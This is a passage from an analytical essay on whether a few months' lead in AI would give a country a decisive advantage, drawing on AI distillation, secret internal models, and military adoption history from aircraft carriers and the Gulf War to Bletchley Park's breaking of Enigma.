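Followers stay close partly because the leaders' knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A product can also show competitors that an idea works, as OpenAI's first reasoning model did. Arbel and Tokson add that Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques, so the copying goes in both directions.

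Distillation is more direct. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, so it gets worked solutions without having to discover them by trial and error. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is nearly 700 exchanges per account, few enough that each account might pass for an ordinary busy customer's.

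Distillation shortens a lead but can't easily eliminate it, because a follower can copy only a model it can already query, and the leader may have a better one by the time the follower finishes training. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI models, similarly describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks. A follower may therefore gain each ability within months of the leader and still be months behind year after year.

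Some technologies spread to rivals much more slowly. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades because they depend on expensive factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to write down. AI models run on those chips, so copying a model does not close a gap in computing power.

A company can also stop the leak by not releasing its model. Outsiders can't distil a model they have no access to, and they may not know that it exists. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Comparisons of released models miss this part of the lead:

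true lead = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

The gap between public releases can differ from the true lead. If a Chinese company releases a model three months after the American model it matches, and the American company had used its model internally for four months before release while the Chinese company had used its own for one, the true lead is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months. The follower may also have secret models, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than the release gap.

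An unreleased model can't spread through the economy, which limits the value of a secret lead. Its owner can still use it for research or hacking, or give a government access to it. Secrecy therefore barely changes the argument about economic adoption, but it makes it less certain that rivals will always notice an advantage in time to respond.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor still held that AI could not remove the obstacles to its own adoption by improving its technical design. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one. Such self-improvement looks less remote now than it did then.

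Two months later, they and the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that the normal-technology view will have failed if anyone builds and deploys such AI within a decade. When earlier machines took over a task, workers moved to another, but strong AGI could take over the new task too. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI can be built entirely in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from real-world use, which would slow its development. All the signatories agree that rapid gains in AI capabilities would be dangerous if made in secret.

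Kapoor and Narayanan make a third concession in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They were discussing misuse, and they still expect rival states to match the best models within months. But a government's hackers are attackers too, so the concession leaves a gap in the argument about great powers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) goes further and suggests that the first country whose AI can improve itself might gain a durable advantage.

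### The conditions

A slow payoff makes a short lead indecisive if all of these conditions hold:

- **The lead is short compared with the time adoption takes to spread.** If it is a tenth of the time from 10% to 90%, the largest gap is about 11 points. If the two are equal, the gap is 80 points.
- **The follower adopts AI about as fast as the leader, or faster.**
- **Power rises roughly in line with adoption.** There must be no threshold at which a slightly better system wins outright.
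- **The leader can't disable its rival, or greatly slow it down, while it is ahead.**
- **No narrow channel gives the leader a decisive result without wide adoption.**
- **The lead doesn't grow faster than the follower can close it**, for example because AI speeds up the leader's own research.

The first condition probably holds for hospitals and old factories, where a lead of three to ten months is short compared with the years that reorganisation has taken. It is much less certain in software. If programmers across a whole country changed over within two years, a six-month lead would produce a 27-point gap in software, even if the rest of the economy had barely started.

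## Do armed forces face the same delay?

Armed forces have usually needed years or decades to get the full benefit of a new technology, mostly because they had to change how they fought. Britain built the first aircraft carrier in 1918, but the US Navy did not settle on a way of fighting with several carriers at once until 1943 and 1944. By contrast, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after first testing one in July 1945, using a type of bomber it was already flying. A lead of a few months could have mattered a great deal with the bomb, though it hardly mattered with carriers.

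### Why some innovations spread slowly

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such differences with his adoption-capacity theory, in which the speed at which a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. He applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018).

The cost of adopting a military technology depends on the price of the hardware and on whether anyone outside the military wants it. Railways spread quickly in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted to ship goods faster, so no country kept a military advantage in railways for long. Stealth technology is expensive and complex and has no civilian buyers, so few countries can copy it.

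Armed forces have to change their organisation more if an innovation alters what they see as their main job or threatens the status of their leaders. Horowitz gives the example of the US Air Force, which is dominated by fighter pilots and was relatively hesitant to invest in drones.

An innovation that is hard to adopt delays the leader, but it delays rivals too. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, and China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent at it in 2018. A navy that has mastered carriers can keep its advantage for a very long time. But the advantage comes from finishing the reorganisation first, and the country that does so may not be the inventor. In the middle of the nineteenth century, every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia was the first to work out how to combine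 them to move armies quickly, and the others then reorganised to do the same.

The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Horowitz admits that it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is open to a technology until it has tried to adopt it. Critics also disputed his measurements in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for international security scholars. His study of how suicide bombing spread used a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility, and the critics argued that size would be a better measure.

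### Aircraft carriers

The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it saw carriers as a way to launch aircraft that would spot targets for its battleships. Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships and came to use the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack by itself.

The British also made an organisational mistake. In 1918 the government merged the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not regain control of its aviation until May 1939. *Naval Aviation Development in World War II* (Lockhart, 2018) describes the consequences. The navy had to adapt land-based fighters, and the Seafire, its version of the Spitfire, often crashed on deck. Senior officers who had never been pilots insisted that fighters carry a second crewman to navigate, which made the aircraft slower. By the end of the war, most of the air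 wings in Britain's Pacific fleet were flying American aircraft.

The US Navy saw what carriers could do long before it organised itself around them. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) describes a 1929 exercise in which the carrier Saratoga made a surprise attack on the Panama Canal, and a 1932 exercise in which the Lexington carried out a mock air raid on Pearl Harbor. The official evaluations focused on operational shortcomings. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King warned against using carriers for sustained attacks.

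By December 1941 the US Navy had seven carriers but no settled doctrine for using them together. In late 1942, during the fighting around Guadalcanal, its carriers operated singly or in loose pairs, improvised their communications and could not reliably direct their fighters. Japanese forces sank the Wasp and the Hornet and badly damaged the Enterprise, whose captain wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine". The Pacific Fleet issued one in mid-1943. By early 1944 its main carrier force, Task Force 58, had standard formations, better radios and radar displays, and a routine for launching successive waves of aircraft.

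Fifteen years had passed since the Panama exercise, but only a little over two since Pearl Harbor. Combat forced the navy to learn much faster than it had in peacetime. Jones disagrees with older accounts that gave most of the credit to American shipbuilding and better aircraft, though he doesn't try to measure how much the new doctrine added.

Japan's case shows more about how much a lead matters. It began the war with better carrier aircraft, more experienced pilots and a more refined doctrine than the United States, so it was ahead in adoption as well as equipment. It used these advantages to cripple the American battleship fleet on the first day, before the United States was ready. But its lead didn't last, because Japan trained pilots too slowly to replace those it lost and adapted less well than its enemy.

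### Tanks in 1940

Germany conquered France in about six weeks in 1940, with roughly 2,400 tanks against France's 3,400 to 4,100. Some French tanks were excellent, and the S35 was among the best, but four out of five S35s had no radio, according to The National Interest's *France Had a Tank That Could Have Crushed Hitler's Best*. The S35's commander also had to aim and fire the gun. German crews could talk to each other, and their commanders had more freedom to act on what they saw.

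France's high command had prepared for a careful, tightly controlled battle that would save lives in a long war. It had created its 1st Armoured Division only in January 1940 and its 3rd in March. The Germans concentrated their tanks, broke through at Sedan and cut behind the French army. British writers such as J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart had also been proposing armoured spearheads between the wars, as the historian Geoffrey Wawro points out in *British and French accountability*, an interview about the campaign.

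*National Power After AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the German method as a new form of organisation built on motor vehicles and radios. The campaign suggests that slow adoption doesn't rule out quick victories. Germany took years to reorganise, but then won in weeks, before France had time to copy the method. The country with the better equipment lost, and nobody could have predicted the winner from a lead of a few months in tank design.

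### Electricity goes to war

In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe extend Ding's theory of diffusion and economic power, which rests on similar evidence, to armed forces. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces in three ways that a single weapon does not. It has many military uses, it raises the output of the factories that supply the forces, and its largest effects come late. They conclude that a military needs a strong civilian industry in the technology, because most of the engineers and improvements are there.

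Few people foresaw how armed forces would use electricity. Writers in the 1890s imagined rays that could destroy armies, but the important uses turned out to be communications, searchlights, controlling guns and, later, radar. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

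Ding and Dafoe trace two electrical innovations through an early and a late adopter.

| Use | First military capability | Widespread use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 years |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938, in the German air force | About 20 years |
| Electric firing of British naval guns | Early 1870s | 1914, in about half the battle fleet | About 40 years |
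| Electrically powered machine guns | 1950s | 1960s, in Vietnam | About 10 years |

The gaps vary too much to support a standard delay. The forty years for naval guns also include a great deal of invention. The British navy began by firing guns electrically. By 1914 a central director could aim and fire a ship's guns together, which required new instruments for calculating range.

Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which had few uses, to check that the delay comes from electricity being a general-purpose technology. They describe the submarine's delay as relatively short. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them. But this thirteen-year gap is almost the same as the one for radio in the British navy. Electricity and the submarine differ more clearly in how many parts of a force each one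 changed than in how long the first important use took.

Their evidence on industry is stronger. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, and its armed forces bought electrical equipment, trained scientists and sponsored research. But it had no leading electrical company and imported essential parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg, early in the First World War, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans learned its marching orders from its messages and took about 100,000 Russians prisoner. Russian submarines were much closer to British ones, which suggests that general backwardness was not the whole problem. But the comparison is imperfect, because those submarines depended on German engines and Russia lost its supply when war broke out.

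The effect of electricity on war production is harder to isolate. In 1914 British factories supplied a force of 154 aircraft, and four years later they were making 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe attribute such surges to cheap electricity. But British manufacturers were then well behind American ones in adopting electric motors, so government orders and the wartime economy must have caused much of the increase.

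They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s, though they allow that adoption may be getting faster. The date rests only on an analogy made before ChatGPT existed. It is also open to the objection David and Wright raised about computers, that a past delay doesn't predict another unless its causes are still there.

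In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects moving first to bring only a limited advantage in most uses of AI, because it is a general-purpose technology that companies in many countries will develop. Ding and Dafoe, by contrast, expect the country with the broadest AI industry to pull ahead. Neither view gives much weight to being a few months ahead with the best model.

### The atomic bomb

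Nuclear weapons had an enormous effect with little reorganisation of the forces that used them. Ding and Dafoe contrast them with electricity for different reasons. They argue that nuclear fission had few military uses and that a country can maintain a strong arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry.

In Horowitz's terms, the bomb was very expensive but easy for an air force to use. The United States spent about three years and $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, including its laboratories and factories. It also had to train a special unit and modify B-29 bombers for it, but it already had the B-29 and had captured islands within range of Japan. Most of the complementary investment was therefore complete before the first bomb was ready. The United States did not have to redesign its whole air force, whereas navies had to redesign their fleets around carriers.

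A six-month lead was long enough to use the bomb against Japan, which had no bomb and was already losing the war. The United States then kept its monopoly for four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but did not come to dominate the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, only about a dozen in mid-1947.

The bomb therefore only partly supports the idea of a narrow channel. Building it took a huge industrial effort, but a single specially trained unit could use it. The technical lead therefore became military force almost at once, but a decisive advantage over another great power requires more than that. Wartime codebreaking, which affected whole campaigns, is a closer match for AI because it also turned information into military force.

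### What did the Gulf War prove?

Aschenbrenner's favourite example of a technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. In Situational Awareness, he estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. In a ground war that lasted 100 hours, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

His claim that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could do the same works only for the longer end of that range. If a century of military progress took ten years, roughly as he expects, research would be going ten times as fast:

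lead needed = 20 to 30 years ÷ 10 = 2 to 3 years

A three-month lead at that pace would equal only about a tenth of the coalition's lead in 1991. If progress were much faster than tenfold, a shorter lead would be enough, but the leader would still have to build the new weapons and train people to use them.

By the 1991 Gulf War, American forces had been practising with their main advanced weapons for between eight and more than twenty years. They had dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam from the late 1960s, and the M1 tank had entered service in 1980 and the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1983. A country that invented equivalent weapons in a few months would have none of that experience.

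In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) argues that experience mattered as much as weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. He starts with evidence that technology alone doesn't explain the result. At least 600 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing and fought back. The US Marines attacked mostly with 1960s tanks, without thermal sights or the Army's newest guns and armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the newest American tanks almost always lost to an expert opposing force with simulated Soviet tanks.

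Poor Iraqi skills alone can't explain the result either. The Israelis in 1967 and the British against Italy in 1941 also faced much less skilled armies, but their own loss rates were at least ten times as high. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons made mistakes far more damaging. The Iraqi Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand did not stop American shells, and in a flat desert it showed gunners where to aim. The Guard's observation posts also failed to warn the main force, so some crews were still in air-raid shelters when the American tanks arrived.

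He tested the idea with simulations of one battle, 73 Easting, in which three American cavalry troops of tanks and other armoured vehicles destroyed an Iraqi brigade. Researchers had reconstructed the battle minute by minute, so they could rerun it with the Iraqi mistakes corrected or American equipment removed.

| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning (as in the real battle) | Thermal sights and control of the air | 2 |
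| No warning | Thermal sights and control of the air | 5 |
| Poor positions | Thermal sights and control of the air | About 2 |
| Neither | Thermal sights and control of the air | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Control of the air | 16 |
| Poor positions | Control of the air | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Neither | 40 |

With both Iraqi mistakes corrected, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles despite their technology. They also lost more than 25 if they arrived strung out instead of in a tight formation, even when the Iraqis still made both mistakes.

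These results come from a model of a single battle, and Biddle says that simulation is not reality. They also give Aschenbrenner more support than Biddle's conclusion might suggest, because an opponent that corrected only one of the two mistakes still lost badly, destroying no more than five American vehicles. Few real armies make no mistakes, so a large technological lead could still be overwhelming against most of them, though it would be much less reliable against a skilled great power.

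AI could also weaken the argument by supplying skill that soldiers need years of practice to acquire. If software flies one drone well, every drone running it flies equally well. Generals would still need to learn how to combine thousands of drones with everything else they command, which is closer to what the US Navy had to learn about carriers.

Other countries studied the war closely. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), the main lesson China's military drew was that its services had to fight together. It also recognised that it needed better personnel, but gave training less weight than Biddle would.

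### How fast are armed forces adopting AI?

The US Defense Department gave its staff access to chatbots very quickly. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website where they can use commercial AI models. The site had 1.5 million daily users by June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), though *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) says only that 1.5 million people use it. In September it had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The department has roughly 3 million military and civilian staff, so it has adopted generative AI faster than the American workforce as a whole.

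Use of the site is weak evidence of fighting power. Officials have boasted of writing reports to Congress with it, as Hale's title indicates, but saving time on reports doesn't make a force better at fighting. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) implies that about a quarter of the weekly users rely on it heavily. According to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026), the department has set up a task force to build the tool into the daily work of units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. This suggests that access alone had not changed how those units worked.

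Approval takes time even for office work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon spent months testing ChatGPT's security before allowing staff to use it on 31 August 2026, and then only for unclassified tasks. The best American public models are only about three to seven months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight ones. If every new model needed months of testing, a rival could have a similar one by the time American soldiers were allowed to use it. Staff already had Google's Gemini, though, so the ChatGPT delay did not leave them without AI.

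Adoption-capacity theory predicts this uneven pattern. A chatbot costs little per user, has a huge civilian market and does not threaten senior officers' careers. Horowitz similarly argued in 2018 that Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, was relatively easy to adopt because it did not threaten the most prestigious military jobs. He blames bureaucratic resistance for the Pentagon's failure to fund further production of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself.

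Swarms of armed drones would require much more change. Horowitz lists some of what an army or navy would need:

- **Procurement:** large numbers of cheap aircraft, where budgets and careers have long favoured small numbers of expensive ones.
- **Data:** software that can cope with a battle unlike those in its training data, and keep working after the enemy shoots down part of the swarm.
- **Training:** officers who understand both combat and AI, with a system of promotion that rewards them for it.
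- **Doctrine:** new plans for combining the swarm with crewed aircraft, satellites and other forces.

His account predates modern language models, which could now help with some of this, for example by writing software or running practice battles. Military leaders would still have to promote officers and agree to buy fewer fighters.

War removes some of these obstacles. Ukrainian units were using hobby drones within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and each side then kept changing its drones and jammers in response to the other's. By 2024 some drones trailed a fibre-optic cable, which no radio jammer could block. In February 2024, nearly two years after the invasion, Ukraine's president ordered the creation of a separate branch of the armed forces for drones. The US Navy took about as long to get from Pearl Harbor to Task Force 58. Human pilots controlled most of the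 drones, so this is better evidence about how fast an army can reorganise than about AI.

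## What does Bletchley Park show about a narrow technical lead in war?

In June 1941 British codebreakers began reading the radio messages of German submarines (U-boats) within an hour of receiving them. For the first 23 days of that month no U-boat in the North Atlantic sighted a convoy, because the Royal Navy was steering the convoys around them. Using the decoded messages only required convoys to change course, whereas navies had needed more than twenty years to learn how to fight with aircraft carriers.

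The codebreaking at Bletchley Park is probably the best historical test of whether a narrow technical lead can affect a war before most of a country's forces have adopted anything new. It took 21 months of war to succeed, and the intelligence it produced, usually called Ultra, then helped quickly. Eight months later, the Atlantic U-boats changed their cipher machines and Bletchley could no longer read their messages.

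### How Enigma worked

Most German military radio messages went through Enigma, a cipher machine that looked like a typewriter with 26 small lamps. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped some pairs of letters, then through three differently wired wheels. A reflector sent the current back through the wheels and plugboard by another path to light the lamp for the enciphered letter. At least one wheel turned with every keystroke, so pressing O repeatedly might produce Q, M, P, W. Anyone with a machine set up the same way could type in the enciphered text and get the original back.

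Enigma operators changed their machines' settings every day, following printed lists. Copeland, in *Enigma*, puts the number of possible settings at more than a thousand million million, so capturing a machine was not enough to read the messages. But Enigma had one weakness, because its reflector prevented any letter from being encrypted as itself.

Polish mathematicians broke the military version of Enigma years before the war. Marian Rejewski, hired by the Polish cipher bureau in 1932, worked out the wiring of the wheels from intercepted messages, with the help of documents that an employee of the German cipher office had sold to the French. At the time, German operators sent the wheels' starting position twice at the start of each message. Rejewski designed a machine, the bomba, that used this repetition to search all 17,576 positions of the three wheels. By 1938 the Poles could find a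 day's settings in two hours or less, according to *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024).

Then the Germans began choosing their three wheels from a set of five. This raised the number of possible wheel orders from 6 to 60, and the Poles could not build enough machines to search them. In July 1939, weeks before Germany invaded Poland, the Poles gave Britain and France copies of Enigma and everything they had learned.

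### How guessed text cut the search

The mathematician Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley expected the Germans to stop sending the starting position twice, which they did in May 1940. So Turing designed a machine, the Bombe, that worked from a guess at the message itself, known as a crib. Some messages were easy to guess because weather stations often began their reports with the same words, and one station confirmed every evening that its beacons were lit as ordered.

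The codebreaker first had to find where the guessed phrase fell. Since no letter could become itself, any position that matched a letter of the phrase with the same letter in the enciphered text was wrong. For a phrase of 25 letters, the chance that a wrong position passes this check is:

(25/26)²⁵ ≈ 0.38

The check therefore removes about 62% of the wrong positions before a machine does any work.

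The Bombe then searched for wheel settings that fitted the crib. Turing's method used loops. In one of his examples, E became A at the second letter of the message and again at the fifth. Suppose the plugboard swaps E with an unknown letter, x. If the wheel setting is right, feeding x through the wheels at the second position and then feeding the result through them at the fifth must give x again. At a wrong setting, this happens by luck about once in 26 tries. With three such loops and 26 possible values of x, the number of false alarms for each order of the wheels is roughly:

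26 × 17,576 × (1/26)³ = 26

A clerk could check a list of that length by hand, because the right settings turned the rest of the message into German. The plugboard was symmetric, so if it swapped A for E, it also swapped E for A. Another mathematician, Gordon Welchman, added a board to the Bombe that exploited this symmetry and let it use cribs with fewer loops or none.

### From the first breaks to the blackout and back

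The German navy was much more careful than the army or air force. It chose its three wheels from eight, which gave 336 possible orders, and its operators used secret tables to disguise the starting position by hand. Turing worked out this procedure in 1939 but could not read the messages without the tables. Bletchley reconstructed the tables using daily settings that a raiding party took from a German trawler off Norway in March 1941.

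| Date | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1940 | Bletchley began reading air force messages regularly | Commanders could make little use of them for a year |
| August 1940 | The first Bombe with Welchman's board arrived | Faster searches, but still no regular naval reading |
| June 1941 | The navy had captured the June settings from a weather ship | Bletchley read U-boat messages almost at once |
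| August 1941 | Bletchley found the naval settings without captured lists | Reading continued, often with a delay of a day or two |
| 1 February 1942 | Atlantic U-boats adopted a four-wheel Enigma | Blackout for more than ten months |
| 13 December 1942 | Bletchley used code books from a sinking U-boat | Reading resumed, with delays of up to ten days |
| 10–19 March 1943 | The Germans changed their weather code | Blackout for nine days |
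| September 1943 | Enough four-wheel Bombes were running | Bletchley usually found the settings within 24 hours |

Historians disagree about which capture mattered most. In *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977), Patrick Beesly, a former deputy head of the navy's Submarine Tracking Room, credited the boarding of U-110 in May 1941. Copeland considers it a minor gain because Bletchley had already reconstructed the tables found on board. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, traces the first regular reading of naval Enigma to settings from two weather ships, though he thinks the books from U-110 helped later.

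The fourth wheel caused only part of the blackout. Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* blames the blackout mainly on a shortage of Bombes that could handle the extra combinations. But the Germans had also issued a new edition of the code book for weather reports, which deprived Bletchley of the cribs the Bombes needed, so more Bombes alone would not have been enough.

On 30 October 1942 three British sailors boarded the sinking U-559 in the Mediterranean and recovered the new code book. Two of them drowned. Bletchley then discovered that U-boats sent their weather reports with the fourth wheel in a neutral position, so that stations with older machines could read them. Testing 60 wheel orders therefore took about 17 hours. If the U-boats had used all 26 positions of the fourth wheel, the same test would have taken 17 × 26 = 442 hours, or about 18 days.

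Senior German army commanders used a different system, the Lorenz cipher, for teleprinter messages to and from Berlin. Bletchley first read current messages in July 1942, using a hand method devised by Turing. In June 1943 it began using a machine called Heath Robinson, and Colossus, an early electronic computer, followed some months later. In March 1944 Bletchley broke the cipher on the link between Berlin and the commander in western Europe, which helped the Allies locate German divisions before the Normandy landings.

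### What the decrypts saved

The clearest evidence is how often U-boats found convoys. Jürgen Rohwer, a historian who had served in the German navy, calculated the rates for the North Atlantic.

| Period | How quickly Bletchley read U-boat messages | Share of convoys intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 1941 | At once | 4% |
| September–December 1941 | After short delays | 18% |
| July–December 1942 | Not at all | 34% |
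| Early 1943 | Often at once | 20% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows. There were only slightly more U-boats on the convoy routes in late 1942 than in late 1941, yet they intercepted almost twice the share of convoys. In early 1943 the share fell again, even though the average number of U-boats had risen from 24 to 40. The jump from 4% to 18% suggests that even a short delay helped the U-boats, since the German command often moved them every day or two. The U-boat fleet was also growing, however, which may explain part of the jump.

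Total losses are a worse guide to the blackout's effect. U-boats sank 216 ships off the American east coast between January and March 1942, largely because the United States had not yet organised its merchant ships into convoys. Rohwer thinks the blackout did limited harm until July, when U-boats began returning to the convoy routes.

Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later became an official historian of British intelligence, tried to estimate the tonnage saved. According to Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941 and 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year. The simple difference is:

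(282,000 − 120,000) × 6 = 972,000 tons

Hinsley cites a higher figure, about 1.5 million tons or 350 ships, which allows for the larger number of U-boats at sea. Erskine calls a similar estimate of 1.5 to 2 million tons "over-simplistic" and says only that the decrypts saved hundreds of thousands of tons. Germany also sent 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean in those months. Bletchley was partly responsible for that too, because Italian decrypts had helped the British sink so many supply ships that Germany had to respond.

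Those sinkings also hurt Erwin Rommel's German army in North Africa. During a British offensive in late 1941, losses rose from 20% to 50% of the supply ships that sailed. Hinsley argues that only Ultra kept Rommel out of Cairo in the summer of 1942.

Some decrypts had an effect within hours. On the morning of 10 June 1944, four days after the landings in Normandy, decrypts revealed the location of the main German armoured force's headquarters. Allied aircraft destroyed it later that day, which ended German hopes of a concentrated counter-attack.

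### Did Ultra shorten the war by two years?

Hinsley's best-known claim is that without Ultra, the Allies might not have been able to invade France until 1946. He argued that Rommel would have taken Egypt, and the Allies would have reopened the Mediterranean at least a year later than they did. The U-boats would have dominated the Atlantic in late 1941 and again in the winter of 1942–43. The Allies would still have beaten them eventually by building ships and sinking U-boats, but too late to invade in 1944. An invasion in 1945 would have met finished coastal defences, jet aircraft and much better U-boats, so the Allies would probably have waited longer.

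According to a British Academy memoir, Hinsley called Ultra a "war-shortener" rather than a "war winner" and thought it had shortened the war by at least one year and perhaps two.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that a later invasion would have meant a longer war. Hinsley admitted that nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have done in the meantime, or what the Allies would have decided about the atomic bomb. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, and Rohwer speculated that the Allies might have dropped it on Berlin. The other estimates are also lower. Erskine thinks that without the code books from U-559 the invasion would probably have slipped to 1945, and Rohwer thinks the Atlantic victory would have come months later, "perhaps many months". The claim that Bletchley Park shortened the war by several months to a year is therefore easier to defend than the claim that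 it did so by two years.

### Other causes of the Atlantic victory

The military historian John Keegan (2007) points out in *The Battle of the Atlantic* that the great convoy battles took place in the first five months of 1943, when the British were frequently reading Enigma in real time. If decrypts had been enough to protect convoys, losses in those months should have been low.

The nine-day blackout in March explains some of the losses. In the first twenty days of that month, U-boats sank 40 of the 202 ships in four eastbound convoys. But about 60 U-boats were then operating on the North Atlantic routes, and their patrol lines were hard to avoid even when the British knew their positions, so the Allies had to start sinking the U-boats instead of evading them.

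The US Navy study *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication* (Behrens, 1954) shows how quickly the battle turned in the North Atlantic.

| 1943 | Merchant ships sunk | U-boats sunk | Ships sunk per U-boat lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 | 3.6 |
| March | 48 | 6 | 8.0 |
| April | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| May | 19 | 34 | 0.56 |

Land-based aircraft sank 30 of these 60 U-boats, surface ships 27 and carrier aircraft three. The Allies had recently gained aircraft with enough range to cover the middle of the Atlantic, better radar, and groups of ships free to hunt U-boats instead of staying with a convoy. Escorts also carried direction finders, which located U-boats from their radio signals with no need to decrypt them. According to HistoryNet, direction finding was more reliable than decrypts, which could be days or weeks old.

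Hinsley accepts much of this. He gives Ultra sole credit for steering convoys around U-boats in 1941, but treats it as one of several causes of the Allied victory in the spring of 1943. Rohwer ranks it first among those causes. The effects of intelligence and military forces are hard to separate, because decrypts helped the Allies send their few long-range aircraft and hunting groups to the convoys that needed them. But decrypts could not replace those forces. In May 1941 the British lost Crete despite having full details of the German plan of attack well in advance, though Germany suffered heavy losses.

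### What the success required

Bletchley began the war with about thirty people and had almost 9,000 by 1945. It was reading about 39,000 Enigma messages a month in 1942 and 84,000 by the autumn of 1943. The operation was small for a war effort, but it was more than a handful of brilliant mathematicians could have managed.

The factory that made the Bombes at first took six weeks to build each one and later finished one a week. Bletchley had only five in June 1941, when it began reading naval messages regularly. Turing saved machine time with a statistical method, done by hand, that reduced the number of wheel orders to test. By the end of the war there were about 200 Bombes in Britain and more than 120 in Washington. The US Navy approved its own design in September 1942 and ran a prototype in May 1943. About 600 women and 200 sailors helped civilian workers build the American machines, most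 without knowing what the machines were for.

Good records mattered as much as machines. Staff read many old decrypts and noted the phrases that particular stations repeated, to use as cribs the next day. *The History of Hut 6*, an internal account of the section that worked on army and air force messages, lists a training syllabus, a research group and daily meetings between researchers and the staff on watch. The section recorded 412 successful breaks in one month.

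The decrypts then had to reach someone who could act on them. The Royal Navy had learned this in the First World War. After the Battle of Jutland in 1916, its codebreakers discovered the German fleet's route home, but they could only report it to staff officers, who did not understand its importance and never told the British admiral at sea. Before the next war the navy created an Operational Intelligence Centre, which could send its conclusions directly to ships. Bletchley sent its decrypts there by teleprinter, and the Submarine Tracking Room combined them with sightings and direction finding to estimate each U-boat's position.

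Where such an organisation was missing, good intelligence had little effect. In 1940 Bletchley read many German messages about the campaigns in Norway and France, but the forces had no secure way to use them. In January 1942 the British warned Washington that U-boats were heading for the American coast. Beesly blamed the poor American response on the lack of an equivalent of Britain's Operational Intelligence Centre. Much of the complementary investment behind the quick success of June 1941 was therefore already in place, and the navy had begun learning how to make such investments 25 years earlier.

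### A lead that depended on secrecy

Germany could have ended Britain's advantage at almost any time by using Enigma more carefully. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected that the Allies were reading his messages. His superiors assured him that Enigma was unbreakable and suggested that the Allies were using direction finding, air reconnaissance or a traitor. He added a fourth wheel to the U-boats' Enigma machines anyway and, without knowing it, stopped Bletchley from reading their messages for most of 1942.

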